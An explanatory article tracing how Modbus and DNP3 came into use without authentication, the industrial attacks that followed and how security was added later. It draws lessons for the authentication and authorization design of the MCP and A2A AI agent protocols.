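# What industrial protocols built without authentication teach designers of AI agent interfaces

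## What do industrial protocols and AI agent protocols do?

A communication protocol is a set of rules for how machines exchange messages and act on them. Industrial protocols are used in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (early 1990s) are two of the best known.

AI agent protocols are much newer. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and starts the steps towards a goal. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. In all four protocols, a short message causes the receiving machine to do something, so it matters how that machine determines which messages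 to act on.

### Reading a tank and opening a valve

A water utility might have a storage tank several kilometres from its control room. A controller beside the tank, a small rugged computer, is wired to a level sensor and to the motor of the inlet valve. Engineers would call it a programmable logic controller (PLC) or a remote terminal unit (RTU), depending on its design. In the control room, a central computer collects readings from this site and many others and shows them on the operators' screens. In DNP3 terms, the central computer is the master and the controller is the outstation.

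Every few seconds, the master requests the tank level from the outstation, which reads the sensor and returns a number. An operator sees that the level has fallen too far and clicks to open the valve. The master sends a command that identifies the valve and the action, and the outstation starts the valve's motor and sends a confirmation. The operator watches the level rise over the next few readings.

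The outstation cannot observe the operator, so it has to act on the message alone. Modbus/TCP, the version of Modbus for ordinary computer networks, cannot check where a message came from, so a device accepts commands from any client that connects to it (Sharif, 2026, *ATTP for Industrial Control Systems*).

### One tool call in MCP

A language model on its own produces only text. It needs other software to look up a record or send an email, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection to that software. The application the user works in, such as a chat program or code editor, is the host. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a function that queries a database. Inside the host, a component called a client maintains the connection to one server. In the maintainers' overview of MCP (2026), the example host is the code editor Visual Studio Code, which creates one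 client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it connects to a server for files on the user's machine.

Suppose the user asks for the weather in New York. The exchange runs as follows, using the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it needs.
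2. The host makes the list available to the language model, which picks the weather tool and supplies "New York" as the location.
3. The host intercepts the model's choice and routes it through the client to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a line of text: 72°F and partly cloudy.
5. The host passes the text back to the model, which writes the user an answer.

The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them by itself. A tool that deletes files or pays an invoice would use the same sequence of messages.

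Much therefore depends on the host, which in the Model Context Protocol controls what connections its clients may open, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation from the servers. Much like the outstation at the tank, the server receives a request but has no direct contact with the person behind it.

### One task in A2A

MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how it works with another agent, perhaps one that another company built and runs. The Agentic AI Foundation now houses both protocols. Its developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route and gives the job to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with before.

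The vendor's agent advertises itself through an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address. The card lists the agent's identity, skills and address, and how callers must authenticate. *Core Concepts and Components in A2A*, a page of the protocol's documentation, compares it to a digital business card. The planning agent, or client agent, reads the card, finds a suitable skill and requests a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The vendor's agent, or remote agent, then opens a task with its own identification number.

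From then on, the client agent follows the task through a series of states. In the simplest case, these are submitted, working and completed, and the remote agent delivers the route as an "artifact", A2A's term for a task's output. The task can also fail, or the remote agent can reject it or pause it while waiting for more information or authorization.

The client agent sees the card, the task's states and the result, but not the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The designers intended this so that companies can let their agents cooperate without exposing how the agents work. This design also lets the remote agent call five other services to find the route without having to disclose those calls in the A2A exchange.

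A single job can use both protocols. In IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, a shop's inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP. When a product runs low, the inventory agent alerts an order agent, which uses A2A to place orders with the suppliers' agents. The shop's manager may approve the general policy but never see the individual order. This is delegation, in which one party acts with authority that another has given it. Here the authority passes through at least two agents before it reaches a supplier.

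Other agent protocols exist, and IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* lists seven. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) counts MCP and A2A among the four most mature and popular, and says most of the protocols that appeared in early 2025 are still largely conceptual.

### Five protections

In everyday use, "security" covers several different protections. Authentication means checking who sent a message. Integrity is assurance that nobody altered a message on the way, and confidentiality is assurance that outsiders cannot read it. Authorization means deciding what an identified sender may do. An audit record lets an investigator establish later who did what, when and on whose authority. A system can have any one of these and lack others, as the valve example shows.

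| Protection in place | What happens at the valve | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The outstation checks the master's credentials when the connection opens, but nothing protects the commands that follow. Someone on the line changes "open to 10%" into "open to 100%". | Integrity |
| Integrity | The command arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, over a connection that accepts anonymous callers. | Authentication |
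| Confidentiality | No outsider can read the command, but a trainee's account can open every valve in the network. | Authorization |
| Authorization | Only the shift engineer may open the valve, but the outstation believes any sender that claims to be the shift engineer. | Authentication |
| Audit | A log shows which account opened the valve and at what time. No rule limited what that account could do. | Authorization |

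A command can also pass every check and leave no record, so nobody can reconstruct the event a month later. For a valve, confidentiality matters less than the other protections, because a stranger who learns the tank level does less harm than one who empties the tank. Confidentiality matters far more for an AI agent that reads medical files or private email.

Authentication and integrity checks alone don't prevent replay attacks. Someone can record a genuine "open valve" command and send it again a week later, and it will still pass both checks. According to Sharif, such a replay can cause physical damage. Designers prevent this by adding a timestamp or a number that the receiver accepts only once.

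Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients normally include their name and version in every request, but this does not authenticate them. The client writes this information itself, and the receiver cannot verify it from the message alone. The protocol's maintainers describe it as an aid to debugging and compatibility.

### Certificates, TLS and tokens

Most modern systems provide these protections with a few standard tools. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular party. A receiver that trusts the signer can verify the other party's identity by checking that it holds the matching secret key. A public key infrastructure (PKI) issues certificates, renews them before they expire and revokes them when a key leaks. Someone has to run the PKI for as long as the equipment is in use.

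TLS is the standard protocol for authenticated and encrypted connections on the internet. On an ordinary website, it uses a certificate to authenticate the site to the visitor, and it can also authenticate a visitor who has a certificate. It keeps messages confidential and intact only within the connection. A compromised intermediary that decrypts a message can still change it, which is one reason Sharif wants every message signed as well.

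OAuth is the common web standard for granting limited access. To let an application read some files without giving it a password, a user approves the request at an authorization server, which issues the application a token. The application attaches the token to its requests, and the token's scopes list what the application may do. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client tries to write to files with a token that does not cover writing. The server refuses and replies that the operation needs the scope `files:write`, which the client can then request. MCP uses "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief can use one until it expires or the issuer cancels it.

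A2A relies on the same web standards. The agent card states which kind of credential a caller needs, and the caller normally sends the credential outside the A2A message. The Linux Foundation notes that since version 1.0, an agent card can also carry a cryptographic signature. The signature lets a reader verify who issued the card, but not whether the agent is competent or honest.

### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY mean

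Whether a product has any of these protections depends partly on whether the specification requires, recommends or only permits them. Technical specifications such as the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* mark these levels with capitalized words defined in RFC 2119, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a product that ignores it does not conform to the specification. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY and OPTIONAL leave the choice to the developer.

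Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP, both in the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and in the July 2026 version. The authorization rules contain many MUSTs. For example, a server MUST check that each token it receives was issued for that server and no other. But these rules bind only developers who adopt authorization, so a server with no authorization at all can still conform to MCP.

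Human oversight has a similar status. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules on tools, there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call. On another page, the MCP maintainers write that hosts "must" (in lower case) obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but add that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. A server has no standard way to tell whether a person approved a call.

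A customer can infer from "Supports MCP" on a product's data sheet that the product can exchange MCP messages, but not that it checks who sent them.

### Where the comparison comes from

In May 2026, the United States National Security Agency (NSA) issued the guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The agency writes that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed, and likens its "flexible and underspecified design" to that of early web protocols. The web moved most of its traffic to TLS after a long delay, so by that precedent, security added late can still succeed. The industrial precedent is less encouraging because, according to Sharif, operators rarely deploy the optional authentication that DNP3 gained later.

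Sharif's internet-draft applies a security scheme for AI agents to Modbus/TCP, among other protocols. An internet-draft is a proposal that any individual may submit to the IETF. This one has no formal standing there and expires in February 2027. In the scheme, each agent carries a signed identity document and signs every command. A gateway device between the agent and the old controller verifies the signature, checks that the agent's trust level is high enough for the command and logs the transaction before passing an ordinary Modbus command to the controller. The controller needs no modification. Writing a value requires a higher trust level than reading one.

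Sharif justifies the proposal by saying that industrial sites increasingly use AI agents for jobs such as predictive maintenance and load balancing, and that these agents reach controllers through protocols decades older than the agents themselves. Where this is true, one system uses both kinds of protocol, and a language model's decision can become a command to a valve.

Modbus and DNP3 came into wide use without authentication. By the time secure versions arrived, so much equipment depended on the old ones that few operators switched. MCP and A2A are now spreading while important protections remain optional. The wider argument, which goes further than either document, is that the designers of MCP and A2A should settle those protections soon, before too many systems depend on versions without them.

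This argument from analogy is only as strong as the likeness between the two cases in whatever caused the industrial outcome, and there are at least three reasons to doubt that likeness. Industrial controllers stay in service for decades, while software can change in weeks. Ghumare reports that almost everything in the A2A guides of 2025 is now wrong in its details. MCP also has an optional standard method of authorization, whereas Modbus/TCP has none. These two differences suggest that the agent protocols will be easier to repair, but the third suggests they will be harder to repair. An agent can prove its identity and still send a harmful command, because text in a web page or an email may have misled the language model that chose the command. The industrial protocols offer little experience of genuine senders that are so easily misled.

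## Why did Modbus and DNP3 have no authentication, and what followed?

When Modbus and DNP3 were designed, a controller usually sat at the end of a private line and only its owner could send it anything. The designers saw little need for authentication and focused on handling electrical noise and equipment faults. Manufacturers later moved both protocols to ordinary computer networks and left the messages almost unchanged.

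### Private lines and small processors

Modicon, an American maker of controllers, published Modbus in 1979, according to the *Energy Management Handbook* (Taylor & Francis, 2020). The controllers exchanged messages over serial lines, which carry one bit at a time. Modbus spread partly because Modicon published it openly and charged no royalties. It was also easy to install and placed few restrictions on how manufacturers used the raw bits and numbers it carried.

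DNP3 is about a decade younger. The company Westronic created it in 1990 and released it to the public in 1993, and a new user group took ownership that October, as Finnan recounts in *SCADA Networking Facilitated Using DNP3* (2011). Electric utilities were its main users, and by about 2010 roughly three-quarters of those in North America had it.

Both protocols protect messages against accidental corruption. A motor starting near a serial cable can flip a bit and change the command the master sent. A serial Modbus message therefore ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the results differ. DNP3 splits long messages into frames, which makes errors easier to detect and repair. Its commands can also take two steps, a selection and then an execution, so one garbled message is unlikely to start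 a motor.

A checksum does not authenticate the sender, because the formula is public and anyone who invents or alters a message can calculate a correct checksum for it.

Leaving out authentication was reasonable on a private line. An attacker had to reach the cable, and someone who could do that inside a pumping station could often turn the valve by hand. The equipment also had little capacity to spare. A serial Modbus request to read a value is eight bytes long and takes about 0.07 seconds to send at 1,200 bits per second, a common speed on early lines. Adding a modern 32-byte authentication code would make the message five times as long, and one master might have to poll dozens of outstations in turn over the same line. *Open Modbus/TCP Specification* (Swales, 1999) describes a function intended to get the quickest possible answer from those slow early networks. Its request is one function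 code, and its reply packs eight on-off values into a single byte.

Modern cryptography was also new in 1979. The US government's standard cipher was two years old, and the first public-key methods, on which certificates depend, were only slightly older.

The line was sometimes a radio link, however. *Modbus Application Protocol V1 1b* lists radio alongside copper and fibre, and Finnan points out that utilities often have radio equipment in places they cannot physically secure. Finnan also recalls an early warning from Australia in 2000, when a disgruntled former contractor operated a utility's sewage pumps 46 times without permission. Authentication would have prevented this only if the utility had also withdrawn the contractor's credentials when the job ended.

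### Twelve bytes and no sender

In Modbus/TCP, the requesting computer is the client and the controller is the server. Swales gives the example of a client that reads one number from a controller. Suppose that this number is the level of the water utility's tank in metres. The client sends twelve bytes, written here in hexadecimal notation, where two characters stand for one byte:

`00 00 00 00 00 06 09 03 00 04 00 01`

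The table uses the field names from Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006). A register is a numbered storage cell that holds one 16-bit value.

| Field | Bytes | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | 2 | `00 00` | Lets the client match the reply to the request |
| Protocol identifier | 2 | `00 00` | Marks the message as Modbus |
| Length | 2 | `00 06` | Gives the number of bytes that follow |
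| Unit identifier | 1 | `09` | Selects the receiving device, for instance one on a serial line behind a gateway |
| Function code | 1 | `03` | States the action, here "read registers" |
| Starting address | 2 | `00 04` | Gives the first register to read, counting from zero |
| Quantity of registers | 2 | `00 01` | Gives the number of registers to read |

The controller replies with eleven bytes, of which the last two are `00 05`. The tank level is five metres.

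None of the seven fields identifies the client. The unit identifier specifies the destination. The client chooses the transaction identifier, which according to Swales is usually zero, and the controller copies it into the reply without checking it. The message has no room for a password, a signature or the time, so nothing in it prevents a replay. A request to change a value has the same header and differs in its function code and data, so it does not identify the client either.

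The network packet around the message does contain the sender's IP address, and the Modbus-IDA guide describes an optional check that uses it. The owner can give a device a list of approved addresses, and the device then closes connections from any other. Because the check covers only the address, it cannot distinguish the operator's control program from a malicious program on the same computer. A device without a list accepts connections from any address.

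Each DNP3 message does contain a source address, and Finnan explains that an outstation with several masters uses it to tell them apart. But the sender fills in the address itself, much as an MCP client fills in its own name and version, and in the original protocol the outstation cannot check it.

### The move to shared networks

Swales worked for Schneider Electric, which by then owned Modicon. Schneider published a draft of Modbus/TCP in September 1997 and the finished specification on 29 March 1999. Swales wrote that it was for use in an "'Intranet' or 'Internet' environment", so the design no longer included a private line. Yet the message kept its serial-line layout from the function code to the end of the data. The specification dropped the old checksum because TCP/IP and Ethernet have their own.

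Swales explained that so many products already used Modbus that "disruption to existing implementations must be avoided", so the messages stayed the same. A gateway could therefore pass a request from an office network to an old serial controller without translating it. Schneider Electric advertised this in an undated catalogue, along with the fact that a device needs neither a powerful processor nor much memory to use Modbus/TCP, and that devices anywhere in the world can communicate with each other.

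Security was one reason Swales built on TCP, since network owners could easily add firewalls and proxies to filter traffic before it reached the controller. Relying on these was defensible in 1999, because the first version of TLS had come out only that January and many controllers would have struggled to run it. But a controller's safety then depended on how well each site's owner and installers kept strangers off the network, and the specification set no requirements for owners or installers.

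Modbus/TCP had few serious competitors in its first years. By about 2002, Schneider considered it technically obsolete and began work on a successor, but Modbus/TCP remained the most popular industrial protocol on Ethernet until about 2012. This is an example of lock-in, since even the protocol's owner could not replace it quickly.

DNP3 moved to Ethernet in 1998. Utilities were supposed to run it on their own isolated networks, so in principle the old assumption of isolation still held. But by 2011, Finnan was describing Ethernet and mobile phone networks as ordinary ways to carry it. Finnan also counts backward compatibility among DNP3's main strengths, because the user group can add technology without making existing systems obsolete. The group added optional authentication this way in 2007.

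Other protocols have a similar history. IEC 60870-5-104, which grid operators use to monitor and control substations, carries an older serial protocol over TCP/IP and has no authentication in its basic form. BACnet, which connects heating, lighting and alarm systems in buildings, usually runs without authentication.

### Kyiv and Lviv

Protocol authentication stops a sender who has no valid key, but not someone who logs in to a controller's settings page with a default password, or who takes over the master and sends commands with its keys. Attackers' reliance on each of these methods varied considerably across the main incidents of the past decade.

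In December 2016, malware later named Industroyer cut the power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It could produce valid commands in several grid protocols, including IEC 60870-5-104, and equipment that used these protocols without authentication could not distinguish those commands from an operator's. Authentication would have stopped the malware from producing valid commands without a key. It might not have prevented the blackout, because the attackers were already inside the grid operator's network and could have looked there for the keys or for a machine that held them.

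The clearest case for protocol authentication is the January 2024 attack on a heating company in Lviv, which involved a program named FrostyGoop. The company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings. Repairs took almost two days, which residents spent in sub-zero temperatures, according to the industrial security company Dragos. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) reports that the attackers manipulated the heating controllers with "legitimate Modbus commands". The commands were correctly formed but unauthorized, and the controllers carried them out because Modbus has no way to verify who sent a command.

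Even so, the missing authentication was one of several weaknesses. The security training organisation SANS reports that the attackers probably entered through an internet-facing router, that the network behind it had little internal separation, and that the attackers obtained users' credentials there. A controller that required a key would have added another barrier, and a strong one if the company had stored the key somewhere the attackers could not reach with those credentials.

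### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. In July 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia's FSB security service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

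CERT Polska, the national incident response team, investigated. According to its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the regional grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The team estimates that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the large heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the company's data.

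The farms and the grid operators communicated through DNP3 or a similar serial protocol, but the attackers had no need to forge a message in either. They broke the contact by damaging the controllers themselves, and authentication in DNP3 would not have prevented that. CERT Polska found other causes:

- Every affected site had a remote access device that anyone on the internet could reach and that asked for a password without a second proof of identity.
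- Many controllers still had the default password.
- Some controllers could verify the manufacturer's digital signature before they installed new internal software, but only if the owner turned this check on. No owner had. The check also had a flaw, since fixed, that made it possible to bypass.
- At two sites, the attackers used a built-in account that would have been disabled automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations.

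The operators' computers at these sites are close to a natural experiment on default passwords. The attackers got into computers that had a default password from their installation and destroyed data, but they failed to break into others that had a different password, and those computers survived.

Another attack on the same day became public only in August 2026. It shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The operators responded quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers had reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile data network that a regional grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that the network was configured to let any connected device contact any other.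 One was a controller at the heating plant that still had its default administrator password.

This repeated the assumption made in 1979, this time about a private mobile network. The grid operator required a serial protocol for the link between its systems and the wind farm's controller, which made it harder to attack the operator through the farm. But it set no rules for the administration page of the mobile router beside that controller. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot control or check how it works.

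Authentication might have helped at the last step. The attackers stopped the plant's controllers through the manufacturer's industrial protocol, then set a password that locked the staff out. CERT Polska mentions no earlier password on those controllers. If there was none, requiring authentication would have put one more obstacle between the attackers and the turbine.

The investigation took more than three months, partly because few records survived. Maintenance was under way that morning, so the plant's staff at first blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the stoppage for information only. To get the turbine running again, they restored the controllers to factory settings, which deleted the logs. The attackers had also damaged the device they had entered through.

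The Polish attack succeeded mostly because of weak passwords and poor configuration, but this is little evidence that protocol authentication is unimportant. Attackers take the easiest route, and few are easier than a default password. If the owners had changed every password, an attacker inside the network could still have used any protocol that doesn't check who sent a command. ITPro's *CISA shares lessons learned from Polish power grid hack* reports that, after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told operators to change default passwords and warned that many still use old protocols in which an attacker can impersonate a device or alter a message.

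### American water systems, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the usual problem has been equipment that anyone can reach from the internet. In May 2025, four federal agencies warned that attackers were targeting such equipment and that the affected systems had default or easily guessed passwords. The first recommendation in CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) is to disconnect industrial devices from the public internet. Another joint advisory, issued on 7 April 2026, attributed attacks on exposed controllers to groups linked to Iran, according to VPN Central's *Censys warns 5,219 Rockwell and Allen-Bradley PLCs are exposed* (2026).

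In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The city of Braham briefly lost its well and treatment plant, as Cheek describes in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026), and utilities in at least seven states reported incidents within days. The attackers changed passwords and locked operators out of their controllers. According to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), which summarises CISA's alert, some communities had to boil their water and some utilities ran their equipment by hand for long periods.

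Cheek found no software flaw to repair in this case, because the attackers got in through devices that were reachable from the public internet. Properly authenticating the sender, either in the protocol or at login, would probably have stopped many of them. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would also have worked, and sooner, but only where the utility knew about the connection. CISA warned that suppliers and contractors sometimes install mobile modems that appear in no inventory. A controller designed for a private line can then end up on the internet without the utility deciding to connect it.

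### How many devices are reachable

The latest broad count comes from Censys, which continuously scans the internet. In early 2026 it observed an average of about 134,000 hosts (internet addresses that respond) offering industrial control services, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024. The United States had over 40,000 of them, about as many as all of Europe. Some 70% were on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered owner of the address is often the telephone company, so researchers who discover an exposed pump controller may not be able to find out whom to warn. The 134,000 figure excludes hosts that Censys (2026) removed in August 2026 because they were probably not real industrial devices.

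Counts of this kind vary a great deal with the method. When the SANS Internet Storm Center compared three scanning services, Censys reported 54,770 exposed Modbus devices, Shodan 33,036 and Shadowserver only about 6,300. Cheek examined the causes of such differences for one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, whose controllers were the target in July. Several of them make the counts too high:

- One site can account for many hosts. In a sample of 434 American hosts, Cheek found 285 groups of neighbouring addresses, each probably a single installation.
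- The responding host is often a modem, with the controller behind it. This was the case for about a third of the hosts.
- Some hosts are decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Cheek found 42 that all reported the same invented serial number.

Other causes make the counts too low. Many devices are online only some of the time. A single snapshot found 1,512 Rockwell controllers in the United States, and a month of observation found 2,810. Some older controllers use a protocol that the usual scans do not look for.

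A device can also be reachable without being open to attack. Cheek's method cannot show what a device controls or whether it has a good password, and it counts a controller with strong authentication the same as one with none. A scan from outside also cannot find a device on a private mobile network. The attackers entered the second Polish heating plant through a controller on such a network, and CERT Polska found that the controller had not been exposed to the internet.

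## How was security added afterwards?

DNP3 and Modbus gained authentication in different ways. DNP3's user group added new messages to the protocol so that an outstation can require proof of who sent a command. The Modbus Organization, which maintains Modbus, kept the existing messages and put them inside TLS. A controller too old for either method can sit behind a gateway that makes the checks for it. All of these protections were added after the protocols were in wide use, so they had to work alongside equipment that lacked them.

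### A challenge before the valve opens

The user group first specified DNP3 Secure Authentication in 2007. The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many electrical standards, included version 2 in its first DNP3 standard, IEEE 1815-2010. The edition that replaced that standard in October 2012 included version 5. The steps below come from *Secure Authentication*, the specification text of version 5.

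The master and the outstation share a secret key. From the key and a message, either of them can calculate a message authentication code, a short number that comes out differently if anyone has altered the message. A checksum, by contrast, needs no key. Suppose the water utility's operator clicks to open the valve at the tank:

1. The master sends the command, as it always did.
2. The outstation recognises the command as critical and holds it. It sends back a challenge, which contains a sequence number and some random data that changes every time.
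3. The master calculates a code from the key, the challenge and the command, and sends the code to the outstation.
4. The outstation makes the same calculation. If the results match, it opens the valve and sends its usual confirmation.

If the results differ, the outstation discards the command and may send an error message. After a set number of failures it stops sending errors, partly so that an attacker cannot learn from them. It must also count failed authentications and similar events, and it can report the totals to other masters, which gives operators a chance to notice an attack on a connection they were not watching.

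Only a holder of the key could have calculated the code, and it would not match if someone had changed "open to 10%" into "open to 100%". Replaying a recording of last week's exchange fails because its code was calculated for last week's challenge. The designers encrypted only the keys, so an eavesdropper can still read the command and the tank level.

An outstation must treat every command that changes an output or a setting as critical, but the specification lets the master decide whether to challenge the readings it receives, such as the tank level. If the master does not challenge the level, someone with access to the line could report that the tank is full when it is nearly empty, and the operator would have no reason to open the valve.

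The device that requires authentication issues the challenge, so a utility can upgrade one end of a link at a time. The specification recommends that a device with authentication still be able to exchange non-critical information with one that has none. This is an insecure fallback, a mode in which a system accepts unauthenticated messages so that old equipment keeps working. The harm is limited because an upgraded outstation can still reject commands from a master that cannot answer its challenge. But an old outstation accepts commands from any sender, even if its own master has been upgraded.

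### The shorter "aggressive" mode

When a command takes two steps, selection and then execution, the outstation challenges both. The table counts every message on the line, including the outstation's confirmations.

| Method | Single command | Selection, then execution |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 2 | 4 |
| Challenge and reply | 4 | 8 |
| Aggressive mode | 2 | 4 |

The extra messages take time on a slow line, so according to the specification the outstation may have to allow a longer interval between selection and execution.

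In what the designers called aggressive mode, the master does not wait for the challenge. It attaches the code to the command and sends both together. Since no new challenge has arrived, the master uses the last one it received and adds a sequence number that rises with each message:

- Challenge and reply: `code = MAC(key, challenge, command)`
- Aggressive mode: `code = MAC(key, last challenge, next number, command)`

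The two sides must complete one full challenge and reply before they can use the shortcut, called aggressive mode. After that, protection against replay depends on the outstation checking the sequence number, because the exchanges don't each include fresh random data. Every product with version 5 must support aggressive mode and let its owner turn it off.

### Session keys and update keys

These calculations use a session key, which the master replaces regularly. Each direction has its own key, which by default lasts about 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, according to *Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2018). To replace the session keys, the master encrypts new ones with a longer-lived update key, which the outstation also holds. A thief who obtains one session key can forge messages only until the master replaces it.

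A stolen update key is much more serious, because its holder can issue their own session keys. By default, someone has to install update keys by a method outside the protocol, such as carrying a USB stick to the site. Version 5 also offers an optional method for changing them remotely. A central authority in the utility approves each change, and the master passes the approval to the outstation.

### What the formal analysis proved

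Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, then at the University of Oxford, published this first security analysis of the complete protocol six years after Version 5 became a standard. They wrote out the protocol's rules for Tamarin, a program that searches for a sequence of events that breaks a stated property. If Tamarin establishes that no such sequence exists, it has proved the property.

The researchers assumed an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages. This attacker may also have stolen some keys, including the session keys of other sessions. Even so, Tamarin proved the following for any number of sessions:

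- When either side accepts an authenticated message, a party that began with the same update key really sent it, and in the same mode and direction.
- Neither side accepts the same message twice.
- The update keys and session keys stay secret unless the attacker steals them, or the keys that protect them, directly.

The analysis also found that a replay attack reported by three other researchers in 2016 would not work. Their model had left out some of the data used to compute the code, and two of the three agreed with this finding.

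These are strong results about the design, but they assume perfect cryptography and products that follow the standard. A programming error or a badly stored key could still let an attacker in. The analysis also left out denial of service, which the protocol has no defence against, so an attacker who can block messages can keep the valve shut without forging any.

Cremers and colleagues also found many details of the standard unclear or missing, and had to choose an interpretation. For example, the standard specifies when a sender must increase its sequence number, but not which numbers a receiver should accept. They assumed that a receiver accepts only a number higher than the last. A manufacturer who read the text differently could build a product that accepts replayed commands in aggressive mode, and the proof would not apply to it.

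The first property establishes only that the sender held the right key, not which person was using it. In the model, the user and the master are a single party, so the analysis could not reveal a fault that DNP3's own experts had already found in how version 5 separated the two.

### Why DNP3 withdrew user authentication

Several people may work at one master, so version 5 allowed each of them a separate user number, update key and set of session keys. Its designers wanted the outstation to "conclusively identify the individual user (not just the device)" so that it could log who had sent a command and limit what each user was allowed to do. For example, it could let the shift engineer open the valve but allow a trainee only to read the level.

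In February 2019, the DNP Technical Committee declared this feature obsolete in bulletin TB2019-001. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (blytkerchan, 2019), a blog post by the chair of the task force behind the bulletin, traces the fault to the use of symmetric keys, where the same secret both creates a code and checks it. To open a session for any user, the master had to hold that user's update key, so it held the keys of the engineer, the trainee and everyone else.

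The master could therefore act as any of its users without their knowledge. An attacker who took over the master while the trainee was on duty could send "open valve" with the engineer's key, and the outstation would find a correct code. The outstation was authenticating the master, whatever user number the message contained.

This defeated both purposes. A limit on the trainee's account worked only while the master used the trainee's key for the trainee's commands. Anyone who controlled the master had the combined permissions of all its users, just when a limit at the outstation was most needed.

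The logs had the same weakness. An entry with the engineer's number proved only that the code was produced with the engineer's key. The engineer, the master or the outstation could have produced it, because the outstation needed the same key to check the code, so an investigator could not use the entry to hold the engineer responsible.

Attributable logs need an asymmetric key pair, in which a private key creates a signature and a public key checks it. If only the engineer held the private key, neither the master nor the outstation could forge the engineer's signature, and an investigator could check it months later. Version 5 had optional key pairs for users, and the specification suggested that users carry their private keys in a physical token. But version 5 used these key pairs only to approve new update keys, and commands still depended on shared keys that the master held.

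The Technical Committee had decided in 2016 to remove the feature, and preparing the bulletin took another two and a half years. The bulletin replaced users with "master-outstation associations", each a named link between two devices with its own update key. A master can have several links to one outstation, each with different permissions, but blytkerchan warns engineers to assume that the master effectively has all of them at once. The committee also had the feature removed from IEC 62351-5, the international standard on which DNP3's authentication is based.

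The withdrawal disrupted almost nothing, mainly because so few products depended on the feature. Suppliers of DNP3 software libraries had built it, but most device manufacturers had never used it, and there were no known compatibility problems between old and new products. The committee advised utilities to stop asking for it. The feature was meant to provide individual permissions and audit records, but it was flawed, and it had stayed in a published standard for more than six years.

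This mistake is relevant to any program that acts for several people. An MCP host that holds its users' bearer tokens is in much the same position as the master, because a valid token does not show the server whether the user or the host initiated the request.

### Version 6 and the unfinished standard

The task force then turned to version 6. In 2019 blytkerchan described plans to move authentication into a separate layer beneath DNP3's commands, where other protocols could use it too. Update keys would never travel over the network, and no human would know them. Technicians would no longer carry keys on USB sticks, so they couldn't keep copies.

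A companion, the Authorization Management Protocol (AMP), gives the central authority a standard way to manage which masters may communicate with which outstations and what is allowed on each link. It also covers enrolment, when a new device joins the system and shows that it belongs there. Version 5 had left much of this to each utility.

Publication has been slow. The IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody revises it within ten years. The 2012 edition of the DNP3 standard became inactive on 30 March 2023, according to IEEE SA's catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Electric Power Systems Communications* (2012). People can still use an inactive standard, but DNP3 no longer has a current edition.

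A revision was under way by then. In January 2024, the working group asked the responsible IEEE committee for permission to put its draft to a ballot, although nobody had thoroughly reviewed about a third of it. The group feared missing the deadline at the end of 2025, when the project's authorization was due to expire. Some members worried about setting a precedent. IEEE PSCCC's *PSCC Main Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that the vote was split and that the chair decided it against the request.

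The ballot took place in 2025, and DNP Users Group's *Cybersecurity Task Force* page links to its documents. That October, a committee of IEEE SA (2025) recommended extending the project to 31 December 2027. In May 2026, IEEE SA still listed the revision as a draft and listed no edition as active. The same month, DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications* included the revision, version 6 and AMP among "recent and current developments".

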